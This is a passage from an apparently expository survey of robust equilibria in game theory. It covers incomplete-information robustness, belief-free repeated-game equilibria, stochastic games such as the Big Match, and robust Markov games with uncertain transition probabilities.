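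If meeting at Left and meeting at Right are worth the same, a similar chain can start from either action, and the game has no robust equilibrium. The main example in the 1995 working-paper version of the article doesn't depend on such a tie. Three players each choose heads, tails or a safe action that pays 1/4. A player who chooses heads or tails gets 1 if his adversary chooses the opposite side, −1 if the adversary chooses the same side, and 0 if the adversary plays safe. Player 1's adversary is player 3, player 2's is player 1, and player 3's is player 2.

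The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. If player 1 showed heads but never tails, player 2 would never show heads, so player 3 would never show tails, and player 1 would have no reason to show heads. If player 1 showed both, he would have to be indifferent between them, so he would earn 0 on average, less than the 1/4 from playing safe. A player who deviates alone from the equilibrium loses 1/4, so it survives all small payoff errors and mistakes.

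Now suppose chance draws n again, with each number slightly less likely than the one before. Each player learns only which group of numbers contains n. Player 1's groups are 0 to 2, 3 to 5, and so on. Player 2's are 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and so on, and player 3's are 0 to 1, 2 to 4, 5 to 7, and so on. The payoffs are nominal except that player 2 always prefers tails at n = 0 and player 3 always prefers heads at n = 0 or 1. The probability that n is 0 or 1 is ε.

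If player 1 learns that n is 0, 1 or 2, he expects player 3 to show heads with probability at least 2/3. Tails therefore earns him at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, which is more than the safe 1/4. Player 2 faces the same kind of choice when he learns that n is 1, 2 or 3, then player 3 when he learns that n is 2, 3 or 4, and so on. The table shows the only equilibrium, with H for heads and T for tails. The pattern repeats every six numbers.

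| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | T | T | T | H | H | H | T |
| Player 2 | T | H | H | H | T | T | T |
| Player 3 | H | H | T | T | T | H | H |

No player ever plays safe, and as ε shrinks, the players' average behaviour approaches an equal mixture of the six combinations in which the pennies are not all the same. Each player earns 1/3 on average, so a small amount of uncertainty makes every player better off.

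Looking for a robust set of Nash equilibria doesn't help, because the game has only one. Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't help either, because every action in the table is better than its alternatives by at least 1/12. The equal mixture is a correlated equilibrium, but slightly different probabilities for n lead to a different one, so no correlated equilibrium is robust either. The argument still holds if the nominal payoffs change slightly, so a whole region of games has no robust equilibrium.

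### Equilibria that survive such doubts

Kajii and Morris prove that a game's correlated equilibrium is robust if it is the only one. The players' private information works like a mediator's signals, so their average behaviour in any nearby game is almost a correlated equilibrium. A player could gain at most εM by replacing some of his actions with others, where M is the difference between his highest and lowest nominal payoffs. As ε shrinks, the players' average behaviour can approach only a correlated equilibrium, so it must approach the unique one. The mixed equilibrium of the inspection game is therefore robust in this sense, although it fails the common-equilibrium test when the costs are uncertain.

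The result concerns only average behaviour, as matching pennies shows. Suppose chance draws n and informs the players as in the Left/Right example, but player 2 always prefers heads at n = 0. In the only equilibrium, neither player ever randomises. As n rises, their choices cycle through heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-tails and tails-heads. At ε = 0.01, each combination occurs between 24.6% and 25.4% of the time, so an outsider who doesn't know n sees almost exactly what the original equilibrium predicts.

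Their other main result covers pure equilibria. Suppose player i's action is a best reply whenever he thinks the others will play their part with probability at least pᵢ. If these thresholds add up to less than 1, the equilibrium is robust. The key step is a bound on how often doubts about other players' doubts can matter. Consider the situations in which every player gives the nominal payoffs a probability of at least his threshold, gives at least that probability to everyone else doing so, and so on without end. In all of these situations, the players can safely keep to the equilibrium. Kajii and Morris prove that their total probability is at least

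1 − ε(1 − min pᵢ)/(1 − Σ pᵢ).

In the Left/Right game, both thresholds for Left are 1/3, so the bound is 1 − 2ε. When ε is 1%, some equilibrium has both players choosing Left at least 98% of the time. In the three-player pennies game, the thresholds for playing safe are each 3/4 and add up to 2.25, so the result does not apply.

Together, these results show that almost every game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has only one equilibrium, pure or mixed, that equilibrium is robust. If it has two pure equilibria, the robust one is the risk-dominant equilibrium, where the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is larger. In the Left/Right game, this product is 2 × 2 = 4 at Left and 1 × 1 = 1 at Right.

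The chains that destroy other equilibria need many possible situations and closely linked information. Kajii and Morris show that if the number of situations has a fixed limit, or if the players' information is independent, every pure equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating is robust. With a doubt of 1%, the chain in the three-player game needs about 200 situations. Some economists, including Ariel Rubinstein, argue that real people ignore such long chains of reasoning. Kajii and Morris reply that people in the three-player game would probably still try to outguess each other, and that their choices would depend on who knew what. Their reply is plausible for a game about outguessing opponents, but less so for Left/Right, where most people would surely meet.

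We could also use a stricter definition of nearby games. If the players are almost always nearly certain of the payoffs, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain, and so on, then every pure equilibrium in which each player would lose by deviating survives. In the late 1990s, two pairs of economists independently defined when two information structures are close enough to give similar approximate equilibrium payoffs. One definition compares what players can tell apart, and the other compares probabilities over their types. Kambhampati (2025) proved in *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* that the two definitions agree if we label the types suitably.

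### Shared interests and unknown signals

The threshold condition becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows. If three people get 2 each when all choose Left, 1 each when all choose Right, and 0 otherwise, the thresholds for Left are still 1/3, so they add up to exactly 1 and the result no longer applies. Later work covers this case with a *potential*, a single function that gives every player's gain from switching. When all players have the same payoffs, those payoffs are a potential. Ui proved in 2001 that an equilibrium is robust if it alone maximises the potential, as Morris and Ui (2026) recount in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, so all three choosing Left is robust. Ui used a slightly weaker definition of robustness, but Pram showed in 2019 that it is equivalent to the original if players in nearby games may correlate their actions. Oyama and Takahashi used a looser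 kind of potential in 2020 to give a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness in games where each player has two actions and gains more from an action when others choose it too.

All these results assume that the nominal model has no uncertainty. Morris and Ui drop this assumption and allow for links between players' information that the analyst has missed. In their example, two players each choose α or β. They both get 1 if they choose the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2, and 0 otherwise. The states are equally likely, and neither player learns anything about them. Each player gets 1/2 on average whatever strategies they use, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

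In a nearby game, chance draws n with the same probabilities as in the Left/Right example. Odd numbers mean state 1, and even numbers above 0 mean state 2. At n = 0, player 1 always prefers α and player 2 wants to choose a different action from player 1. Player 1 learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and player 2 learns only which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … contains it. In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses α on {0}, β on {1, 2}, and keeps alternating from set to set, while player 2 chooses β on {0, 1}, α on {2, 3}, and alternates in the same way. For every n above 0, their actions match in state 1 and differ in state 2, so both get 1, even though each player considers the two states almost equally likely when n is above 1.

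As ε shrinks, the players behave as if a mediator who knew the state had told each of them what to do, though neither recommendation by itself reveals anything about the state. No ordinary equilibrium of the nominal model approximates this behaviour, so none is robust. The mediated outcome is robust, and it maximises the expected potential. Morris and Ui prove that in every game with a potential, the set of mediated outcomes that maximise its expected value is robust, provided that no player learns anything new about the state or the others' information from the recommendations. They also show that in a game with a potential where players gain more from higher actions when others choose higher actions, an ordinary equilibrium is robust if it is the only one that maximises the expected potential.

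## Long-run games with an unknown state or unknown discount rates

Players may have no common equilibrium when they play a game once, but have one when they repeat it. Repetition lets them respond to what the others have done, and the same threat of punishment can deter deviations in several models even if no single action is best in all of them.

In the duopoly, the price is 100 minus total output, and the firms know only that the unit cost c lies between 10 and 22. A single round has no common equilibrium. Now suppose the firms choose their outputs every month, see each other's choices, and follow a plan in which each produces 20. If either firm departs from the plan, each firm produces its maximum of 50 in the next month and then returns to 20. A departure during the punishment restarts the punishment. The table gives one firm's monthly profit.

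| | c = 10 | c = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce 20 | 1,000 | 760 |
| The firm chooses its best reply to 20 | 1,225 | 841 |
| Both produce 50 | −500 | −1,100 |
| The firm chooses its best reply to 50 | 400 | 196 |

If c = 10, a firm that cheats on the output of 20 gains 225 this month and loses 1,500 in the next. A firm that refuses to take part in the punishment gains 900 this month, but the punishment then takes place next month and the firm again loses 1,500. If c = 22, the firm gains 81 from cheating or 1,296 from refusing to punish, and loses 1,860 in either case. At both costs, the firm does better to keep to the plan if it values next month's profit at least 70% as much as this month's. The same is true at every cost in between, so the plan, which is collusion at consumers' expense, is an equilibrium in every model.

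### Belief-free equilibria

*Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information* (Hörner and Lovo, 2009) studies repeated games between two players. One of finitely many states is drawn at the start and determines the payoffs in every round. Each player may have private information about the state, and both observe every action. A strategy profile is a *belief-free equilibrium* if, in every state, it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game with that state's payoffs. Subgame perfection means that each player's strategy is a best reply after every possible history, including those in which someone has deviated. Belief-free equilibrium therefore applies the ex post equilibrium condition used in auctions again after each round.

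Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which only player 1 knows the state. Each player chooses X or Y. In state 1, X means cooperating and Y means defecting, and in state 2 it is the reverse. With payoffs that fit their example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets −1. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the opponent does. There is no ex post equilibrium because player 2 would have to choose Y in state 1 and X in state 2 without knowing the state.

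In the repeated game, the two players can cooperate. Player 1 announces the state at the start of each round, and both then choose the action that counts as cooperating in the announced state.

- If player 2 chooses the wrong action, he has to cooperate for the next four rounds while player 1 defects.
- If player 1 chooses the wrong action, player 2 ignores the announcements for the next four rounds and plays X, Y, X, Y. Player 1 defects throughout, which earns him 6 instead of the 8 he would get from cooperation.

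If player 1 fails to defect during his own punishment, the punishment continues, so he only loses by this. Any other deviation during a punishment starts a new punishment for the player who deviated. The plan is an equilibrium in both states if the players value the next round at least 90% as much as the current one. Player 1 has no reason to lie about the state. If he names the wrong state while the two are cooperating, both defect and he gets 0 instead of 2. If he does so while player 2 is being punished, he ends up cooperating alone.

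He repeats the announcement every round because, if he made it only once, a player 2 who suspected a lie would expect the wrong actions forever and might no longer want to follow the plan. With repeated announcements, player 2 expects the truth in the next round, so he loses little by going along with a false one. Hörner and Lovo use repeated announcements in their general proof, then show how players who cannot talk can send the same messages through their actions.

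### Punishing in all states at once

A player will follow a plan only if the others can punish him for leaving it, so his payoff must be at least the lowest they can force on him. Hörner and Lovo call this condition *individual rationality*. For player 2 this is the usual condition, because player 1 knows the state and can choose his punishment to fit it. But player 2 has to punish player 1 in both states with a single strategy. The table shows what player 1 earns in state 1 and in state 2.

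| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses X | 2, 0 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 chooses Y | 3, −1 | 0, 2 |

By alternating between X and Y, player 2 holds player 1 to an average of 1.5. Player 2 can do better by responding to what player 1 has done. Before each round, he adds up what player 1 would have earned so far in state 1 and subtracts 1 for each round played. He chooses Y if the result is above zero and X otherwise. Choosing Y lowers this total by 1 or 2, and choosing X raises it by 1 or 2, so it always stays between −1 and 2. Player 1's average in state 1 therefore approaches 1. The two numbers in each cell add up to 2, so player 1's average in state 2 also approaches 1. For example, if player 1 always defects in state 1, he earns 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and so on.

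This is a case of *approachability*, a theory that David Blackwell published in 1956. It asks when a player can steer a vector of average payoffs into a given region, whatever his opponent does. Here the vector lists player 1's average payoff in each state, and the region contains all vectors in which he gets at most vⱼ in state j. By Blackwell's theorem, player 2 can steer the averages there if and only if

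Σⱼ pⱼ vⱼ ≥ b(p) for all probabilities p over the states,

where b(p) is the most that player 1 can guarantee himself in a single round whose payoffs are averaged across the states with weights p. In the example, the condition says that v₁ and v₂ must not be negative and must add up to at least 2. Player 2 could hold player 1 to 0 in state 1, but only by allowing him 2 in state 2.

There is a second condition, *incentive compatibility*. No player may gain by behaving throughout as if he had different information. If P(a | j) is the share of the time that the players use the action pair a in state j, with later rounds discounted, then player 1 requires

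Σₐ P(a | j) u₁(a; j) ≥ Σₐ P(a | k) u₁(a; j) for all states j and k.

Every belief-free equilibrium meets both conditions. Conversely, Hörner and Lovo prove that sufficiently patient players can achieve any payoffs in the interior of the set that the conditions define. Payoffs on its boundary may or may not be achievable. In zero-sum games the set has no interior, so the theorem does not cover them.

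### When no payoffs qualify

In some games, no payoffs meet both conditions. In the following example from Hörner and Lovo, player 1 knows the state and player 2 does not.

| | Left, state 1 | Right, state 1 | Left, state 2 | Right, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, −4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 10, −4 |

Player 2's strategy must be a best reply even if he is certain of the state, and he could then guarantee himself more than 0. The players can therefore use the cell that gives him −4 at most a fifth of the time, which limits player 1 to 10/5 + 4/5 = 2.8 in each state. But player 1 could hide the state, which player 2 needs to know, by ignoring it and tossing a fair coin between Up and Down. Against Left he then averages 5.5 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, and against Right the averages are reversed. The two averages always add up to 6, so he gets at least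 3 in one of the states, which is more than 2.8.

This problem cannot arise if only one player is informed and the other knows his own payoffs. If both have private information, it can arise even when each knows his own payoffs. Suppose two people decide every evening between a concert and a film. Player 1 is either flexible or stubborn. If flexible, he gets 3 if both go to the concert, 1 if both go to the film, and 0 if they split up. If stubborn, he gets 1 from the concert alone, 1.01 from the concert with player 2, and 0 from the film. Player 2 has the same two possible types, with concert and film exchanged. Each player knows his own type but not the other's.

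A stubborn player 1 can guarantee himself 1, so he must be at the concert at least 99% of the time. A flexible player 2 facing him can guarantee himself 3/4 and must get nearly all of it from concerts, so the two go to the concert together at least 72% of the time. A flexible player 1 could pretend to be stubborn and earn at least 3 × 0.72 = 2.16. By the same argument, a flexible player 2 must also get at least 2.16. When both are flexible, their payoffs would then have to add up to at least 4.32, but they can add up to at most 4. The argument holds if the stubborn type's bonus for company is below 1/35.

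Many economic games avoid these difficulties because they have a punishment that works in every state. In most auctions, for example, a bidder can deny the others any profit by bidding more than the object could possibly be worth. Firms can flood the market, as in the duopoly. But these games then have so many robust equilibria that the concept is of little use for prediction, since plans like the one above also support many outputs other than 20.

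### Three or more players

With two players, it is always clear who has broken a plan, but with more, two players may contradict each other and nobody else can tell which of them lied. *Belief-free equilibria in games with incomplete information* (Hörner, Lovo and Tomala, 2011) extended the theory to any number of players by adding a condition, *joint rationality*. It requires that, for every contradictory set of reports that one liar could have caused, there is a response that gives each suspect no more than his equilibrium payoff in each state in which he would be the liar.

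The working-paper version, by Hörner, Lovo and Tomala (2009), includes a small game that fails this test. Two advisers know the state, and a manager who does not know it chooses West or East. In state 1, West gives each adviser 1 and the manager 0, while East gives each adviser 0 and the manager 1. In state 2 the payoffs are reversed. The manager's strategy has to be a best reply even if he is certain of the state, so he must get 1 in both states and the advisers must get 0. Suppose adviser 1 reports state 1, adviser 2 reports state 2, and the manager then chooses West with probability q. If the true state is 1, adviser 2 is lying and gets q. If it is 2, adviser 1 is lying and gets 1 − q. At least one of these payoffs is above 0, so an adviser would gain by lying in at least one state, and the game has no belief-free equilibrium.

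With a third informed adviser, the manager could go by the majority. Hörner and colleagues study games with at least three players whose combined information identifies the state. They show that some payoffs are sure to qualify, whatever the payoff functions are, if and only if at least three players can tell any two states apart. If some outcome is bad for every player in every state, the players can use it to punish contradictory reports. It is then enough that the state can be identified without any one player's information.

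Hörner and colleagues also allow for states that no player can tell apart, as in the duopoly, where neither firm knows the cost. Better information can only enlarge the set of payoffs that meet the conditions, so the conditions are hardest to meet when no player can tell the states apart.

### Stochastic games and impatient valuations

The plan in the duopoly also works for all discount factors of at least 0.7, so neither firm needs to know how patient the other is. This robustness is easy to achieve because every month is alike. If today's actions affect tomorrow's opportunities, the right action may depend heavily on how much a player cares about the future.

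A *stochastic game* describes such situations. In each round, the game is in one of several states, and unlike in the last examples, the state may change between rounds. The players act simultaneously, and their actions and the current state determine the payoffs in that round and the probabilities of the next state. Climate policy is an example in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, by Abraham Neyman. A country that cuts its emissions bears a cost today but lowers the chance that the climate moves to a worse state and stays there. How much it should cut depends on its own discount rate and those of other countries, and these rates are uncertain and disputed even within a government.

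Neyman describes a player's time preferences by an *impatient valuation*, a list of weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ … that add up to 1. A stream of payoffs g₁, g₂, g₃, … is then worth

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + …

The only requirement for an impatient valuation is that a later round never counts for more than an earlier one. The average over the first n rounds is one example, with weights of 1/n for those rounds and 0 afterwards. Discounting at a constant rate r is another, with weight r(1 − r)ᵗ⁻¹ on round t.

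The distance between two valuations is the largest difference between their weights in any one round. Discount rates of 5% and 10% per round give valuations that are 0.05 apart. Patient players' valuations can be close even if they look very different. The average over 1,000 rounds and the average over a million are less than 0.001 apart, since neither gives any round a weight of more than 0.001.

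### A stable approximate equilibrium

Let U be a set of possible valuations, or of combinations of valuations if there are several players. Neyman asks for a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium for every combination in U and gives each player a payoff that varies by at most ε across U. The limit on payoff variation lets players estimate what the rest of a long game is worth without knowing the valuations exactly. A game has *robust equilibria* if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that a profile of this kind exists for every set U in which any two members are less than δ apart.

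The second requirement can fail even when the first is trivial. In Neyman's counterexample, a single player has no choices to make. In rounds nⁿ to (n + 1)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, he receives 1 per round if n is odd and 0 if n is even, so the runs of 1s and 0s keep getting longer.

| Rounds | Payoff in each | Average from the start to the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 26 | 0 | 0.12 |
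| 27 to 255 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 256 to 3,124 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3,125 to 46,655 | 1 | 0.94 |

Each run is so much longer than everything before it that it dominates the average. The averages over the first 3,124 and the first 46,655 rounds are valuations only about 0.0003 apart, but they give the stream values of 0.07 and 0.94. Later runs give pairs that are even closer together but whose values differ even more. Every strategy is optimal, yet the player's payoff never stabilizes. The example needs infinitely many states because its states have to record the round.

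### Which games have robust equilibria

In this example, average payoffs never settle down as the horizon grows. A *uniform equilibrium payoff* is a list of payoffs vᵢ, one for each player, that average payoffs over long horizons can settle on. For every ε > 0, there must be one strategy profile and one number of rounds N such that, over any horizon longer than N, each player i gets at least vᵢ − ε on average and cannot get more than vᵢ + ε by deviating. In a game with several states, the payoffs vᵢ may depend on the initial state.

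Neyman proves that a stochastic game with finitely many states has robust equilibria if and only if it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. With infinitely many states, the equivalence holds for a slightly weaker version of the uniform equilibrium payoff condition.

For one direction, all sufficiently patient valuations form a set of small diameter, and a robust profile for that set has the stable long-run payoffs that the definition requires. For the other direction, suppose a valuation puts half its weight on the first ten rounds and spreads the rest thinly over a very long future. The players can treat the early rounds as a short game with a final payment of half the uniform equilibrium payoff in the state they have reached. They play an equilibrium of the short game and then switch to the long-run strategies. Small changes in the weights hardly affect either part. Neyman shows that, for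 any ε, finitely many plans of this kind cover all valuations.

No single plan does well under every discount rate, however, and the theorem guarantees nothing when the set U is large. Suppose a player can receive either 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, or nothing in the first round and 1 in every later round. If the first round has weight w, these options are worth w and 1 − w, and choosing between them with a fair coin is worth 1/2 whatever w is. If w lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the coin is at most 0.05 worse than the better option. If w could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, as in a government whose members disagree sharply about how much the future matters, the coin may be 0.4 worse, and any other strategy may do even worse.

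Several kinds of game are known to have uniform equilibrium payoffs and therefore robust equilibria. Eilon Solan proved this in 1999 for three-player *absorbing games*, in which the players can leave at most one of the states. Nicolas Vieille proved it in 2000 for all two-player games with finitely many states and actions. It also holds for finite games with perfect information, where at most one player has a choice in each state. Whether all finite games with three or more players have a uniform equilibrium payoff was still an open problem when Neyman's paper appeared in July 2026. Neyman had already proved that they do in continuous time, where players can react at any moment.

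### Why a mediator helps

The open problem does not arise if a mediator can send the players private signals during the game. Solan and Vieille showed in 2002 that every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff of this kind. By Neyman's theorem for mediated play, every such game therefore also has robust correlated equilibria.

Correlated equilibria also let behaviour adjust gradually. With ordinary equilibria, each of the finitely many plans covers a range of discount rates, and a small change in one player's rate may switch the players to a plan under which they behave quite differently. A mediator can smooth the transition by choosing between neighbouring plans at random, with probabilities that change gradually with the players' valuations. This works because the set of correlated ε-equilibria is convex. If no player can gain more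 than ε by disobeying under either of two plans, the same is true when the mediator draws one of them and tells the players which.

Ordinary equilibria lack this property. In the Left/Right game, meeting at either place is an equilibrium. But if each player tosses his own coin to choose a place, the players miss each other half the time, and the result is not an equilibrium of either model.

### The Big Match

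A finite stochastic game with known valuations has an equilibrium in *Markov strategies*, which depend only on the current state and the round number. If the valuations are known only approximately, the players may also have to consider earlier play. The standard example is the Big Match, a two-player zero-sum game that Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. In each round, player 1 stops or continues while player 2 chooses Left or Right. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

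| | Player 2 chooses Left | Player 2 chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |
| Player 1 continues | 0 in this round | 1 in this round |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round. If player 1 knows how long the game lasts, he can guarantee himself 1/2 by stopping with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds are left. Suppose he plans for 1,000 rounds in this way and player 2 always chooses Right. Player 1's average over the 1,000 rounds is exactly 1/2. But he has almost certainly stopped by then and gets 0 in every later round, so his average over a million rounds is below 0.002, even though the valuation that averages over 1,000 rounds and the one that averages over a million are less than 0.001 apart.

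No other Markov strategy does better against all long horizons. If player 1 is sure to stop eventually, player 2 can always choose Right, and player 1 ends up with 0 for ever. If player 1 may never stop, then after some point the chance that he will still stop is negligible. Player 2 can choose Right until then and Left afterwards, which gives player 1 almost nothing whether or not he has stopped by then. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) states that no stationary or Markov strategy can "uniformly guarantee a positive number here". In an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's strategy must guarantee him nearly the value of the game, so Markov strategies cannot provide a robust equilibrium.

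David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a strategy that works in 1968. Let m be the number of times player 2 has chosen Right so far, minus the number of times he has chosen Left. Player 1 stops with probability

1/(m + M + 1)²,

where M is a fixed whole number. Take M = 10, so that he stops in the first round with probability 1/121. If player 2 keeps choosing Left, m falls to −10 after ten rounds and player 1 then stops for certain, if he has not done so already, and gets 1 for ever. If player 2 always chooses Right, player 1 becomes less and less likely to stop. With probability 10/11 he never does, and he earns 1 in every round.

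Player 2 cannot gain much by switching between Left and Right. Suppose player 1's position has the score (k − 1)/(2k) when he is about to stop with probability 1/k². If he stops, his score becomes the payoff he then receives, which is 1 or 0. Whichever action player 2 chooses, the expected score after the round equals the score before it. The score starts at 5/11 and stays below 1/2 while the game continues. As long as the game continues, player 2 has chosen Left at most ten more times than Right, so player 1's average payoff so far is close to 1/2 or higher. His expected long-run average is therefore at least about 5/11 over every sufficiently long horizon, and he can bring this guarantee as close to 1/2 as he likes by choosing a larger M.

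History matters here even though m doesn't affect what the players can do or earn from now on. Neyman explains that a player who has to do well under several valuations may need to use the past to balance them. If a run of good rounds has already secured a decent result under some valuations, he can focus on the others. The usual advice to ignore sunk costs doesn't apply to player 1 because it assumes that he knows how to weigh the present against the future.

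The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy requires player 1 to remember only one number, but that number can keep growing. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) notes that earlier near-optimal strategies for stochastic games need a number of memory states proportional to the number of rounds played, and constructs strategies that need fewer. Neyman shows that Markov strategies, which don't need such memory, are enough for robust play in finite zero-sum games with perfect information and in finite *irreducible* games, where the same group of states keeps recurring whatever the players do. Neither kind of game lets a player make an irreversible choice, like stopping in the Big Match, at the same moment as his opponent chooses.

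## Markov games with uncertain transition probabilities

Players in a stochastic game may know exactly how much they value the future but be unsure of the probabilities with which their actions move the game from state to state. For example, a fishing firm can look up the price of cod, but it may have only a rough idea of how likely heavy fishing is to wipe out the stock.

Most recent work on this problem comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where programs often learn in a simulator that does not quite match the real world. Researchers in this field call stochastic games "Markov games" and use "robust Nash equilibrium" to mean a worst-case equilibrium.

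### The worst-case value of a policy

Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the game moves to state s′ if the players choose the combination of actions a in state s. U now contains every P that the players consider possible. A stationary policy gives a player's action probabilities in each state, whatever happened before. If the players follow the policies π and discount each round by a factor γ below 1, player i's worst-case value from state s is

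Vᵢ(s; π) = min over P in U of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is his payoff in round t. Roch and Wang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, define a robust Nash equilibrium as a set of policies from which no player can raise his worst-case value by deviating alone.

Such policies need not be an equilibrium for every P in U. Suppose two firms share a fishing ground whose stock is either healthy or gone. While the stock is healthy, a firm earns 2 per round from light fishing and 3 from heavy fishing. Each firm that fishes heavily adds p to the chance that the stock disappears after the round, and once gone it never returns. The firms know only that p lies between 0.02 and 0.2.

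Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If a firm earns r per round and the stock disappears with probability c after each round, the firm's value satisfies V = r + 0.9(1 − c)V, so V = r/(0.1 + 0.9c).

| | Firm's value if p = 0.02 | Firm's value if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both fish lightly | 20 | 20 |
| The firm fishes heavily, its rival lightly | 25.4 | 10.7 |
| The firm fishes lightly, its rival heavily | 16.9 | 7.1 |
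| Both fish heavily | 22.1 | 6.5 |

Heavy fishing is better at p = 0.02 whatever the rival does, and light fishing is better at p = 0.2. The models therefore have no equilibrium in common. Threats produced a common equilibrium in the repeated duopoly, but they cannot do so here. At p = 0.02, each firm can secure 22.1 by always fishing heavily, and the two together cannot earn more than twice that. In every equilibrium of that model, both therefore fish heavily until the stock is gone, whereas at p = 0.2 either firm would rather fish lightly.

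A higher p never helps a firm, so firms that maximize their worst-case payoff plan for p = 0.2. Both then fish lightly, which guarantees each a payoff of 20. If p is 0.02, each has a regret of 5.4.

With a narrower range, the game can have common equilibria. If p lies between 0.06 and 0.1, every model has one equilibrium in which both players fish lightly and another in which both fish heavily.

In *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Guo, Curmei and colleagues (2020) study common equilibria of stochastic games in which only the payoffs are uncertain. They give a sufficient condition for a common equilibrium to exist, treating each player in each state as a separate player, and leave uncertain transitions to future work.

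### Rectangular uncertainty

Most of this literature assumes that U is *rectangular*, which means that nature can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state. If U is (s, a)-rectangular, nature can also choose separately for each combination of actions within a state. If U is only s-rectangular, the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked.

Without rectangularity, a plan that is best at the start may not be best later. Suppose a courier is equally likely to be sent north or south. In either place he can take the road and earn 4, or wait for the ferry and earn 10 if it comes and nothing if it doesn't. The only ferry comes to the north with probability θ and to the south with probability 1 − θ, where θ could be anything from 0 to 1.

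Before he knows where he is going, the courier should plan to wait for the ferry in both places. This earns him 5θ + 5(1 − θ) = 5 on average whatever θ is, while always taking the road earns 4. Once he is in the north, he prefers the road, although he has learned nothing about θ, because waiting now guarantees him only 0 and the road still guarantees 4. The plan was safe only because a θ that is bad for waiting in the north is good for waiting in the south, and he can no longer end up in the south.

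*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) calls a policy optimal if it is best for a given probability distribution over starting states, and uniformly optimal if it is best for every such distribution. Waiting in both places is optimal if the courier is equally likely to start in the north or the south, but he has no uniformly optimal policy. In a game, the other players would also foresee that he would abandon his plan.

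Rectangularity removes the conflict by letting the two probabilities vary separately. Waiting then guarantees nothing in either place, so the courier prefers the road both before and after he learns his destination. But his guarantee falls from 5 to 4, because the set now includes a model he knows to be false, in which the ferry comes to neither place. An analyst who assumes rectangularity for convenience may therefore make the players more cautious than their information justifies.

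The rectangularity assumption is harmless in the fishery. The original set is not (s, a)-rectangular, because a single number p determines the risk both when one firm fishes heavily and when two do. Letting the two risks vary independently, the first from 0.02 to 0.2 and the second from 0.04 to 0.4, adds new models, but p = 0.2 is still the worst case.

### The robust Bellman equation

With a rectangular set, a player can plan one round at a time. Fix the other players' policies and suppose that player i already knows the worst-case value V(s′) of continuing from each state s′. If the players choose a in state s, he can be sure of

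Q(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′)V(s′),

where the sum is over the next states s′ and the minimum is over the probabilities p that U allows for s and a. Nature's choice here doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, so the worst case for the whole plan is the worst next step followed by the worst continuation. This step fails for the courier, because a low chance of a ferry in the north rules out a low chance in the south.

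If the game has a fixed number of rounds, the player can start from the last round and work backwards. If it goes on for ever, the future looks the same each time he reaches a given state, so V must satisfy

V(s) = maxₓ Σₐ x(aᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Q(s, a),

where x is his own mixture of actions in state s and π₋ᵢ gives the others' probabilities. This is the robust Bellman equation. In the fishery, a firm with a light-fishing rival compares 2 + 0.9V with 3 + 0.9 × 0.8V. At V = 20 these are 20 and 17.4, so it fishes lightly and V reproduces itself.

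The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at V differ by at most d in every state, the right-hand sides computed from them differ by at most γd, because averages, minima and maxima cannot widen the gap and the future counts only γ times as much as the present. Repeatedly substituting the results back into the equation therefore shrinks the gap to zero.

### Existence in discounted games

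The existence proof for one-shot games relied on the fact that a mixture of two strategies guarantees at least the average of what they guarantee separately. Stationary policies do not always satisfy this condition. If a firm tosses a coin in every round to choose between light and heavy fishing while its rival fishes lightly, it guarantees itself 13.2, which is less than 15.4, the average of the two pure policies' guarantees of 20 and 10.7. Values are not linear in the policy because each round's choice also affects how many later rounds there will be.

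The Bellman equation avoids this difficulty. If U is (s, a)-rectangular, the expression to maximise in each state is linear in x once we know V. Any mixture of player i's best actions in a state is then also best, so the set of policies that are best from every state is convex. Since V is unique, it changes continuously with the others' policies, and limits of best replies are best replies. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium in stationary policies if there are finitely many states and actions and the sets of possible probabilities are closed.

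Erim Kardeş, Fernando Ordóñez and Randolph Hall proved in 2011 that discounted games with any finite number of players have a robust Nash equilibrium, even if the payoffs are uncertain too. Roch and Wang point out that this proof relies heavily on the uniqueness of V.

### Zero-sum games with two worst cases

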